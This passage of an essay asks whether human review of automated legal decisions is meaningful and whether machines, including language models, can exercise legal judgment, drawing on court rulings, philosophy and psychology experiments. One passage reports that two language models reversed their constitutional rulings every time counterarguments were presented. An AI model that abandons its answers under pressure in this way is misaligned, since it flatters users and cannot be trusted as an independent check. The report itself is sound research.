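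Loomis argued that the company's secrecy prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly used his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help her decide whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

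No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack clarified that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record their reasoning about the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She added that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

The court's main evidence that the score had not determined the sentence came from the sentencing judge, who said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. That may be true, but he never had to sentence Loomis without the score, and he had reason to defend his decision. The other factors that the justices said supported the sentence were not fully independent of the score. One was Loomis's criminal history, and COMPAS uses information from the offender's criminal file.

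In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the ruling in practice. He said that, all else being equal, a high score would make someone much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. The difficulty is greatest in close cases, where any factor with some weight can change the outcome. The court did not explain how a factor that changes the outcome differs from a determinative one.

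In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. A mother had sued to make a health insurer provide her autistic child's treatment free of charge. The appeal judge ruled in the child's favour and included in his judgment ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions, such as whether an autistic child is exempt from therapy fees. The Constitutional Court found that he had not handed over his judicial function, since he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It told judges to be open about using such tools, check the output and keep responsibility for the reasoning.

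The order of events is easier to verify than a judge's account of his own thinking, at least if the judge keeps dated drafts. But the Wisconsin and Colombian courts both accepted the machine's contribution largely because they thought it had changed nothing. Their reasoning gives little guidance to a judge who wants to use a machine because it might notice something the judge has missed.

### Influence on the outcome

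In cases under Article 22 of the GDPR, the organisation usually wants to show that a person made the decision, because the article then does not apply. Uber took this position against four drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. Its internal protocols required them to examine other facts before confirming fraud.

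The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had closed three of four drivers' accounts by solely automated means. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that staff had contacted those drivers or let them respond. It found that the staff's reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, and the court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened.

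A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) discusses that result in connection with a Dutch civil procedure rule on uncontested statements. The two courts therefore seem to have differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The appeal court's approach is more realistic, because a driver can't see what a risk team does with his file and so has no basis for contesting the company's account.

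An interview with the driver is better evidence than a written protocol that the staff influenced the decision, because the driver's answers can give them information the software did not have and might change their minds. The interview doesn't prove that the staff took those answers seriously.

In one of the linked judgments, drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola wanted to know about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court treated such automated processes as decisions too, so Article 22 can apply to a company's routine management of its workers as well as to dismissals. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court did not let the companies use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Eurofound also reports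 that a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply.

Regulators took up similar complaints about Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The dispute is over whether anyone took part at all, which should be easier to settle than whether a reviewer's part was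 meaningful.

In the 2026 Dutch collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation acting for drivers argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its system assigns each ride to a driver and sets the pay. The court has not yet accepted these claims. If it does, and none of the article's exceptions applies, Uber would need meaningful human involvement in these decisions, which it makes far too often for anyone to consider each one properly.

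### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied a related test to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the resulting score. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

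In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

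The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it made no difference that people at the bank might have taken part, because they followed the scores in almost every case.

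If loan officers' decisions nearly always agree with the scores, that is imperfect evidence that the scores influence them. If the scores are accurate, officers who study every file carefully might also refuse nearly everyone who scores badly. To tell whether officers are deferring to the score, a court would need to know what they decide without seeing it. The CJEU did not ask for this comparison.

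The ruling would make little sense under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, since nobody at SCHUFA reaches a conclusion about a particular loan. But the Australian judges were deciding whether a letter bound the tax office, while the CJEU was deciding who owed OQ the protections of Article 22.

One of those protections is an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the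 regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

For the benefit applicant, such an explanation could be as short as saying that she would have received the benefit with three nights a week away instead of four. The GDPR expressly entitles people to this kind of information about automated decisions. An office that can show a caseworker made the decision may therefore owe the applicant less explanation under data protection law, although administrative law may still require reasons.

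### Authority to overrule the machine

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. It sent some far from home while colleagues with lower rankings got the places they had wanted. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote the objection that an impersonal computer mechanism cannot evaluate individual cases, which officials do in a traditional procedure. Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* describes three rulings by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, as a U-turn from a lower court's hostility to algorithms.

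In *Sent. n. 2270* (April 2019), the Consiglio di Stato treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had written. The authority therefore had to make it understandable, and courts had to be able to review it fully. Software could not exercise discretion, so officials had to do so when they designed it. This reasoning works reasonably well for the hand-coded program in the benefit office, because a programmer chose the four-night rule and can defend it, but less well for the classifier, because nobody chose how much each night away should count.

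In December the court went further. Studio De Michelis' *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises its view that authorities should generally be encouraged to use computer procedures. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary matters, which Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does exclude. But it required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated decision. The ministry lost because it had not disclosed how its algorithm worked. Marchetti (2021), in *La garanzia dello human in the loop*, notes that Italy had no general legislation on public authorities' use of AI, which left the courts to regulate it after the fact.

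The Italian requirement concerns what a person can do, but an official may have full power to reject a recommendation and never use it. An Uber employee with no formal power to decide could still persuade a manager to keep a driver. Authority matters most when the reviewer disagrees with the machine, and a court needs other evidence to tell whether she ever considers disagreeing.

### The twenty-second approval

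None of these courts ruled on a benefit office like the one in the example, but their tests can be applied to it. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, the caseworker probably made the decision. Unlike Celantano, she could see the result and intended to send it, and the majority set no minimum amount of thought. But the trial judge, whose findings the majority relied on, expected an official to consider the application and the reasons given for it. Twenty seconds would hardly be enough for that if the file contains a letter about the mother's illness. Justice Kerr would readily find that a decision was made, since a refusal sent in the normal course of the office's work looks like a decision to anyone who receives it.

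The caseworker's decision is less likely to count as hers if she needs reasons of her own. She could write that the applicant sleeps elsewhere on most nights, but the classifier based its score on that fact, so this would not be an independent reason. A note that the flat was nearly empty and the applicant had registered with a doctor near her mother would provide one. The Colombian court's reasoning is even less favourable to the caseworker, because she saw the machine's answer before forming a view.

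The Amsterdam court would probably find that the machine made the decision. The office would have to show what the caseworker contributed, but its log shows only twenty seconds of review and no call to the applicant, much like the cases of the three drivers whom Uber never contacted. Under the SCHUFA test, a court would also look at the office's other files. If caseworkers confirm 99 of every 100 recommended refusals, the score may count as the decision even in a case that one of them studied for an hour. If they reject a third of the recommendations, a quick confirmation might mean only that the case was easy, but this case is not easy.

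On a literal reading of the Italian requirement, the caseworker needs only a working "reject" button and permission to use it. A stricter court might also ask whether she had enough time and information to use it sensibly.

Influence is the most useful of these tests when a law requires a human reviewer for her judgment. The Amsterdam court's attention to the interview suggests that courts should assess influence by asking whether the reviewer obtained information or considered reasons that could have changed the result. The test should not depend on how often she disagrees with the machine.

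A second machine might pass that test. Suppose the office replaced the caseworker with a language model that read the letter, asked the applicant how long she expected to be away, and sometimes overturned the classifier. The model would influence the outcome more than the caseworker did in her twenty seconds, and the office could authorize it to reject recommendations. It would still fail any test that expressly requires a human. It would probably also fail the majority's test in *Pintarich*, unless a court were willing to call its processing mental.

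## Whether applying a rule needs judgment that a machine lacks

The majority in *Pintarich* required a mental process but did not explain what it adds to a decision. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and most of them identify judgment as what machines lack. Several of their arguments were sound when hand-coded programs were the only machines available. To establish a difference in kind, an argument must also hold for language models and any better machines that follow.

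### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), defined judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule, and argued that no rule can supply it. Suppose the caseworker can't tell whether the applicant's flat is her "main home", and her manager explains that a main home is the place around which a person organises her life. The caseworker must now decide whether the applicant organises her life around the flat. A third rule would raise another question of this kind, so at some point she has to apply a rule without consulting another. Kant thought that people could practise judgment but could not learn it from instructions, and said that a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

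As an argument about machines, which Kant did not discuss, the regress has five steps:

1. To apply a rule, a decider must settle whether the case falls under it.
2. Further rules can't settle this by themselves, because the decider would have to apply them too.
3. Every decider must therefore apply some rule without guidance from another, and this takes judgment.
4. A machine only follows rules.
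5. A machine therefore depends on somebody else's judgment.

The fourth premise is the weak one, although it is true of the hand-coded program. The processor compares the number of nights with four. It has nothing to interpret, but only because a programmer had already decided to use nights as the measure of "main home".

A learned model also follows exact rules when it multiplies and adds numbers, but none of these rules is about homes. The caseworker's brain cells presumably obey the laws of chemistry, and nobody concludes from this that she lacks judgment. If following fixed laws at the lowest level rules out judgment, it does so for both the caseworker and the model. Kant also held that examples sharpen judgment, and developers likewise use examples to fit a model.

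This reply is only a partial defense of the classifier, because someone reduced each file to a number of nights before the model received it, and much of the judging happened at that stage. A language model receives the wording of the rule and the applicant's letter directly. Its abilities come from the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, but the caseworker also learned from other people.

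### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the problem its best-known legal form in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbidding vehicles in a public park plainly excludes cars, but may or may not exclude bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where judges can't deduce the answer and have to consider what the law ought to be. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he added that principles of interpretation can't remove the uncertainty, since they are also general rules whose words need interpreting, which is the regress Kant described.

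Hart's picture suggests that machines could decide the settled cases and people the debatable ones. In his reply of the same year, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a reason to doubt that cases can be divided this way. He imagined local patriots wanting to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial.

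Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first breaks the rule as written, but the second is more like the people it was meant to keep out. Fuller argued that even easy cases are easy only because we know roughly what the rule is for.

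Fuller's examples yield an argument against handing the core to a machine:

1. Whether a case is settled or debatable depends on the purpose of the rule.
2. A machine has no grasp of purposes.
3. A machine therefore can't tell when it has left the settled core.

This is a serious objection to the hand-coded program, which refuses the woman who nurses her mother without detecting that hers is a hard case. The one-number classifier has the same defect. The second premise is harder to defend when the machine is a language model, because people can ask it what a rule is for and it can use the answer. The park example is a poor test of this, since the training text probably contains a lot of discussion of Hart and Fuller.

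Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked two language models whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution stops a state governor from moving into someone's house. The amendment bars the quartering of soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT answered that it does not stop the governor, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered that it does, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. Coan and Surden considered neither answer simply wrong.

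Claude's answer is the kind of reading that Fuller thought a literal-minded decider would miss. One answer doesn't establish that the model grasps purposes, but it makes it hard to flatly deny that it does. Experiments are needed to find out how often models follow the letter of a rule where people would follow its purpose, and a tendency either way would be a difference in degree.

### Obeying a rule or merely matching it

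Arulanantham points out that Hart acknowledged a debt to Ludwig Wittgenstein in his discussion of legal rules. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein described a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding two. The pupil continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil may take the new explanation in an unexpected way too.

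Saul Kripke made the problem sharper in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and invented a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. What fact about her makes 125 correct and 5 a mistake, given what she meant by "plus"? Her past answers don't decide it, because they all fit both plus and quus. An instruction in her mind wouldn't decide it, because the instruction would itself need interpreting. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't decide it either, because people are also disposed to make errors, and a disposition determines only what she will do, not what she ought to do.

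Benefit offices face a practical version of this problem. Suppose an office has always treated tenants' hospital stays as temporary absences. Its past decisions fit both the rule "absence because of illness" and the rule "absence because of the tenant's own illness". The woman nursing her mother is the first applicant for whom the two rules give different results, so no one can tell from the old files which rule the office was following.

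Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, apply the problem to judging. They imagine that the head of the US Supreme Court turns out to be a machine. A commentator on the paper reports their conclusion in *John Roberts* (2014), a post on the law blog Balkinization: even a robot that fooled everyone about its humanity could not be a judge. Their case rests largely on these steps:

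1. Judging requires obeying the law, not just producing results that match it.
2. Obeying a rule requires more than regular behaviour.
3. A machine has only regular behaviour.
4. A machine therefore can't judge, even if every result is correct.

But Kripke's sceptic was asking about a person. If nothing about her past behaviour, thoughts or dispositions makes it true that she meant addition by "plus", she is no better off than the machine. Kripke argued that only the designer's intentions make one of a machine's outputs correct and another a malfunction. Those intentions are open to the same sceptical question, so the problem applies to people as well as machines, although some readers take Kripke's argument to show that machines cannot follow rules.

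In Kripke's own solution, which he drew from Wittgenstein, other people count someone as adding if her answers generally agree with theirs and she accepts correction when they don't. By that test, a language model that changes its rulings after a tribunal reverses one has at least some claim to be following the rule. Kerr and Mathen also hold, however, that a machine lacks the shared social history from which legal customs grew, and no improvement in performance would give it that history. This would be a real difference in kind, but they would still have to explain why a correct and correctable ruling needs such a history.

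The quus example does show a difference in degree between people and models. People tend to continue a series in similar ways, so a teacher seldom meets a pupil like Wittgenstein's. A model may match officials on every past case, as the essay grader often matched teachers, and still differ sharply from them on an unusual one. Agreement on past cases is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will decide new ones than of how a new colleague will.

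### Calculating, reckoning and judging

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished calculating from judging. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer and answered "nothing", but Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask the question.

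Weizenbaum conceded that computers could make judicial decisions, and that some might be correct. His objection was that the grounds would always be ones that no person should accept:

1. Judging human affairs properly requires an understanding that comes from living a human life.
2. A computer has not lived one, so its intelligence is alien to human concerns.
3. Nobody should therefore give a computer such decisions, even if it decides correctly.

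Better software would not refute this argument, but it depends almost entirely on its first premise. A judge who has never had a sick parent can still decide the benefit case properly by listening and reading, and a language model is trained on a large written record of what illness does to families. If the objection is instead that the applicant deserves a decision from someone who shares her condition, Weizenbaum is making a claim about dignity, and the machine's skill is irrelevant.

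Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is skilled calculation, which for him includes what learned models do. Judgment is ethically committed deliberation by someone who takes responsibility for whether her thinking fits the situation. She knows that the world is separate from her description of it, and she cares when the two disagree. The classifier has only the entry "four nights away" on a form, while a caseworker with judgment would recognize that the entry may be misleading about the applicant's life.

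His argument has roughly this form:

1. To judge a case is to hold one's description answerable to the world, and to care whether it is right.
2. A machine processes descriptions but has no stake in their truth.
3. A machine therefore reckons without judging.

A language model can meet some of Cantwell Smith's requirements through its behavior. It can point out that the form and the letter conflict, and an office can let it ask the applicant which is right. He also requires caring, and a fluent expression of concern is not evidence that the model cares. But Cantwell Smith treats judgment as an ideal that people reach through upbringing and culture, and often fall short of. By his standard, a caseworker who copies the score without thinking is reckoning too. His case against machines covers existing methods and their foreseeable successors, not every possible artificial system. His distinction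 therefore separates good deciders from bad ones at least as much as it separates people from machines.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the most practical of these arguments in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula based on facts such as age and profession gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare and nobody in the sample used to build it had one.

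People who want a human in the loop often argue along these lines:

1. A formula uses a fixed list of variables.
2. Sooner or later a decisive fact will turn up that is not on the list.
3. A person can recognise such a fact the first time she meets it.
4. A person should therefore be able to override the formula.

Suppose the benefit applicant writes that her mother has died and that she will sleep at the flat every night from tomorrow. The classifier's record still shows four nights away, so her score stays at 0.50, below the 0.6 threshold, and the office still refuses.

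Adding a field doesn't solve the problem. Let m be 1 if a carer's duties have just ended and 0 otherwise, and add it to the classifier's formula with a weight w:

z = 2.0 − 0.5 × (nights away per week) + w × m

If m is 0 in every old file, w × m is also 0, and every value of w gives the same penalty, so the data can't determine the weight. With four nights away and m equal to 1, z equals w, so the office would have to set w to at least 0.41 by hand for the applicant to succeed. A person would then be deciding how much a bereavement counts, which is the judgment the classifier was supposed to replace.

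A language model that reads the whole file can use almost any fact that someone can put in writing, so the first premise no longer holds. Meehl explained that people can use the news about the leg because they know that a broken leg is disabling and that going to the cinema requires moving about. This general knowledge lets them connect the news to the prediction without earlier cases of professors with broken legs. Language models acquire a great deal of such knowledge in pretraining, so a model could conclude from the letter that the absence is over, even if no previous applicant had written anything similar.

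The model may still give the letter too little weight, and it can't use a fact that nobody wrote down. A caseworker who visits the flat has an advantage because they might see that the applicant has already moved back, but one who only reads the file won't learn this either.

Meehl was not defending human discretion. His book reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them statistical prediction did at least as well as clinicians. Dawes, Faust and Meehl later wrote in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions.

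A caseworker's ability to notice a decisive fact is useful only if she can also recognise when there isn't one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formula is wrong in ten files that contain a genuine broken leg and right in 85% of the others. The caseworker corrects all ten. She also overrides sixty ordinary files, turning nine wrong answers into right ones and fifty-one right answers into wrong ones. In total, she has gained nineteen correct decisions and lost fifty-one.

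### Judgment as whatever works

Many of these replies assume that a machine has judgment if it does what judgment does. Philosophers call the general view functionalism: what makes something a mental state or capacity is the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Applied to legal decisions, judgment is whatever reliably produces apt ones. The case for this is fairly simple:

1. People credit a judge with judgment because of how she handles a wide range of cases, and nobody inspects her brain.
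2. The same evidence should support the same conclusion about a machine.
3. A machine that handles the same range equally well therefore has judgment.

Success on ordinary files would prove little about whether a machine applies rules "reliably", since Wittgenstein's pupil also followed the rule correctly up to 1000 before going wrong. A fair test would have to include strange cases and new rules. It is also hard to test whether a decision is "apt" where a standard is debatable or an official has discretion, because there may be no agreed answer to check it against. But appeal tribunals review human decisions in such areas by asking whether the official considered what mattered and stayed within the law, and they could ask the same about a machine's decision.

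Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, accepts that functional equivalence is enough in mathematics but doubts that it is enough in law. Few people care whether a calculator is really doing mathematics if its answers are correct. Law's authority, however, may depend partly on people deliberating and giving reasons to one another, so a perfect copy of a ruling might still lack some of that authority. Avery leaves the question open. This is one of the few objections that would still apply if a machine performed flawlessly, but anyone who raises it accepts that the machine can apply the rule and doubts only that it has the standing to bind anyone.

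### Judgment moved elsewhere

Some legal scholars argue that language models can't take human judgment out of law at all. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, call this the "law of conservation of judgment":

1. Hard constitutional questions require choices between values.
2. A model's answer depends on such choices in its training, its design and the wording of the question.
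3. Using a model therefore moves these choices to another person or stage, and does not eliminate them.

They illustrated this in 2024 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They told each model to act as a Supreme Court justice and decide whether all bans on elective abortion before viability were unconstitutional, and whether to overrule the precedent that let universities consider race in admissions. They asked each question in four versions. One specified no method, one called for a liberal "living constitution" approach, and two described originalism, which treats the text's original public meaning as binding, either briefly or at length.

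The two models agreed on all eight prompts. When given no method of interpretation, both followed precedent. The short originalist instruction led them to reject precedent on both abortion and admissions. With the longer one, which stressed that original meaning is often indeterminate, they followed precedent again on abortion. The article's text and its results table are inconsistent for admissions under that instruction. When Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments, both models reversed their answers every time.

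They describe the exercise as an illustration, not a robust experiment, and far more capable models have since replaced the two they used. The abortion counterarguments they reproduce are one-sided and end with a request to rewrite the decision. The reversals show how compliant the models were, but not whether their decisions would have stayed the same if the prompts had presented both sides.

The third premise is right that somebody's values enter at every stage, but it doesn't follow that people always make the judgment. Nobody told the two models in the Third Amendment example whether to read "soldier" literally. If the choice occurred anywhere in that exchange, it occurred in the models, through training that no one had designed for the question. Coan and Surden accept that models may be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

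Their argument is more useful for deciding at which stage to require a human. Suppose the benefit office instructs its language model to treat time spent nursing a relative as a temporary absence. Whoever writes that instruction decides hundreds of cases, possibly leaving nothing for the caseworker who signs the letters to decide. A law that requires only the caseworker's signature therefore puts the human at the wrong stage.

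Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further and argue that judging must remain human. They focus on judges who use models to find the "ordinary meaning" of legal words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, used three models to define "physically restrained" in a case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Their definitions consistently required tangible force. Newsom concluded that the robber should not have received a longer sentence for restraining his victim.

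Pruss and Allen grant, for the sake of argument, that a model could predict very accurately how ordinary people read a rule. They still object:

1. The meaning of a legal word depends on its context, and someone must choose which context counts.
2. That choice is normative, so no survey or body of text can settle it.
3. A prediction of how people would read a rule is therefore not a judgment about how it applies.
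4. A judge who adopts the prediction as her ruling has failed to judge.

One of Pruss and Allen's examples is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender employees. Justices Gorsuch and Alito both claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of the words in 1964 but reached opposite results. They disagreed about whether public attitudes in 1964 were part of the relevant context, and more data about those attitudes would not have resolved the dispute. Pruss and Allen would let a judge treat a model's output as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, but never ask the model whether a parent with a pushchair broke a rule against vehicles in the park.

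This objection works well against using a model as an opinion poll, and it would work equally well against a poll of real people, as Pruss and Allen recognise. But a judge can also ask a model to compare the reasons for and against applying the rule to pushchairs, given the harms it is meant to prevent. The model's answer would then be an argument that other people could assess about how the rule should apply.

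Pruss and Allen also object that models carry hidden values from their data and developers, and that the US Constitution assigns cases to judges. Hidden values are a good reason for caution, though Coan and Surden note that judges' true motives are often unclear even to the judges themselves. The constitutional objection is about who has authority to decide, so it would exclude even a model that reasoned better than any judge.

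### Computable law as a category error

Zheng (2026), in *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice*, makes the broadest claim, that the attempt to make law computable is a category error. If so, better engineering would be no help, just as no better thermometer could measure the temperature of a promise. Zheng's argument covers hand-coded systems and language models alike:

1. Legal reasoning depends on purpose, moral commitment and social context.
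2. Computation, whether it follows written rules or imitates patterns in text, has none of these.
3. Law and computation are therefore structurally incompatible.

The history of the field fits a less drastic explanation: programmers could not write down everything a caseworker knows about mothers, illness and flats. In *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, Franklin (2012) reviewed fifty years of work that had failed to produce fully automated legal decisions, and found that the obstacles were the same ones that made common sense hard to formalise. These obstacles defeat a method that requires people to write everything down, but a machine may still be able to acquire the knowledge in another way, as language models have to a considerable extent.

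It also explains why the regress, Fuller's objection and the broken leg succeed against hand-coded programs, and mostly against classifiers with fixed variables, but not against language models. In the older systems, a person had to decide beforehand which facts would count. In *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, Samuel (2023) criticizes some AI research for relying on old, discredited assumptions about legal knowledge. This criticism applies most strongly to a system whose designers had to adopt a theory of law before building it.

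In *Deconstructing the Dichotomy*, Aytekin shares the worry that AI threatens public deliberation and participation in law, but rejects strictly dividing human from computational reasoning. Aytekin draws on Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who described law as a prediction of what courts will do. This view makes law look more computable. But it suits a lawyer advising a client better than a judge, who can't decide a case by predicting her own ruling.

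A language model can take account of two of the three things on Zheng's list, purpose and social context, at least as far as its decisions show. It could lack the third, moral commitment, and still give the mother's illness exactly the weight a conscientious caseworker would. A tribunal that compared the two decisions without knowing which was the model's would then have no grounds for calling only one of them a correct application of "main home".

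## Experiments on whether stated reasons show how a decision was made

People who want a human to decide often point out that a person can explain the decision. A caseworker who refuses a benefit can tell the applicant why, and the applicant can then correct a mistake or prepare an appeal. But a language model can write reasons too, so the question is whether a person's reasons are more likely to be faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested faithfulness in much the same way, by arranging for something to influence a choice and then checking whether the explanation mentions it.

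### Stockings, accents and switched photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several experiments in which people failed to report what had influenced their answers. In one, researchers asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known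 detergent, or that their mothers used it.

An experiment in which students judged a teacher is closer to what a caseworker does. The students watched an interview with the teacher, who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold and rigid. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Students in the cold group said that these traits had made them dislike him, although his coldness had made them dislike the traits. A caseworker who dislikes an applicant could similarly find her story unconvincing and sincerely believe that the story caused the dislike.

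Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually don't observe its cause, but infer a plausible one, much as an outsider would. Their evidence was that people who had only read a description of an experiment made predictions very similar to the subjects' own reports. On this theory, explanations are often correct when the real cause is obvious. But this gives the benefit applicant little assurance, because the caseworker can find plausible reasons in housing law whether or not they influenced her.

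Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their experiments. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A planted cause may have been only one of several, so subjects may have been right that something else mattered more. The experiments tested explanations given seconds or minutes after a choice, so they do not rule out that people could explain their choices better if they paid attention to their thinking while deciding. Critics later reanalysed one of the experiments and found evidence that its subjects had some access to their mental processes.

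These experiments mostly compare groups, so they can't prove that a particular shopper was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%.

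Raters who did not know which choices were real found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the two sets of reasons. Some participants cited features that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the real choice sometimes still influenced the explanation.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment confirmed that participants had not just been afraid to say that something odd was going on. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) reports that shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision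 making* cites later evidence that the effect persists when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

These choices affected no one else and did not require the participants to apply a rule. A caseworker who has a signed file and her own notes would probably notice if someone reversed her decision. But the experiment undermines one common test of sincerity, because the participants' reasons were just as detailed and confident for choices they had never made.

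### Judges' intuitions and the parole boards

Judges have more training and practice in giving reasons, so they might do better. "Blinking on the Bench", an article on how judges decide cases, describes a three-question test that researchers gave to trial judges in Florida. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, not the ten cents that first comes to mind, which would bring the total to $1.20. The 252 judges who answered all three questions got 1.23 right on average, and 31% got none right.

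ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making* reports that researchers concluded judges mostly decide by intuition, and found that irrelevant information, such as an absurd settlement demand, could influence them. A judge would be unlikely to cite such a demand in a written opinion, and might not know that it had affected her award. In an unpublished experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students learned what one person had done, then estimated how people would behave on average. They reported relying moderately on that person's behaviour, whether their estimates had followed it closely or not at all.

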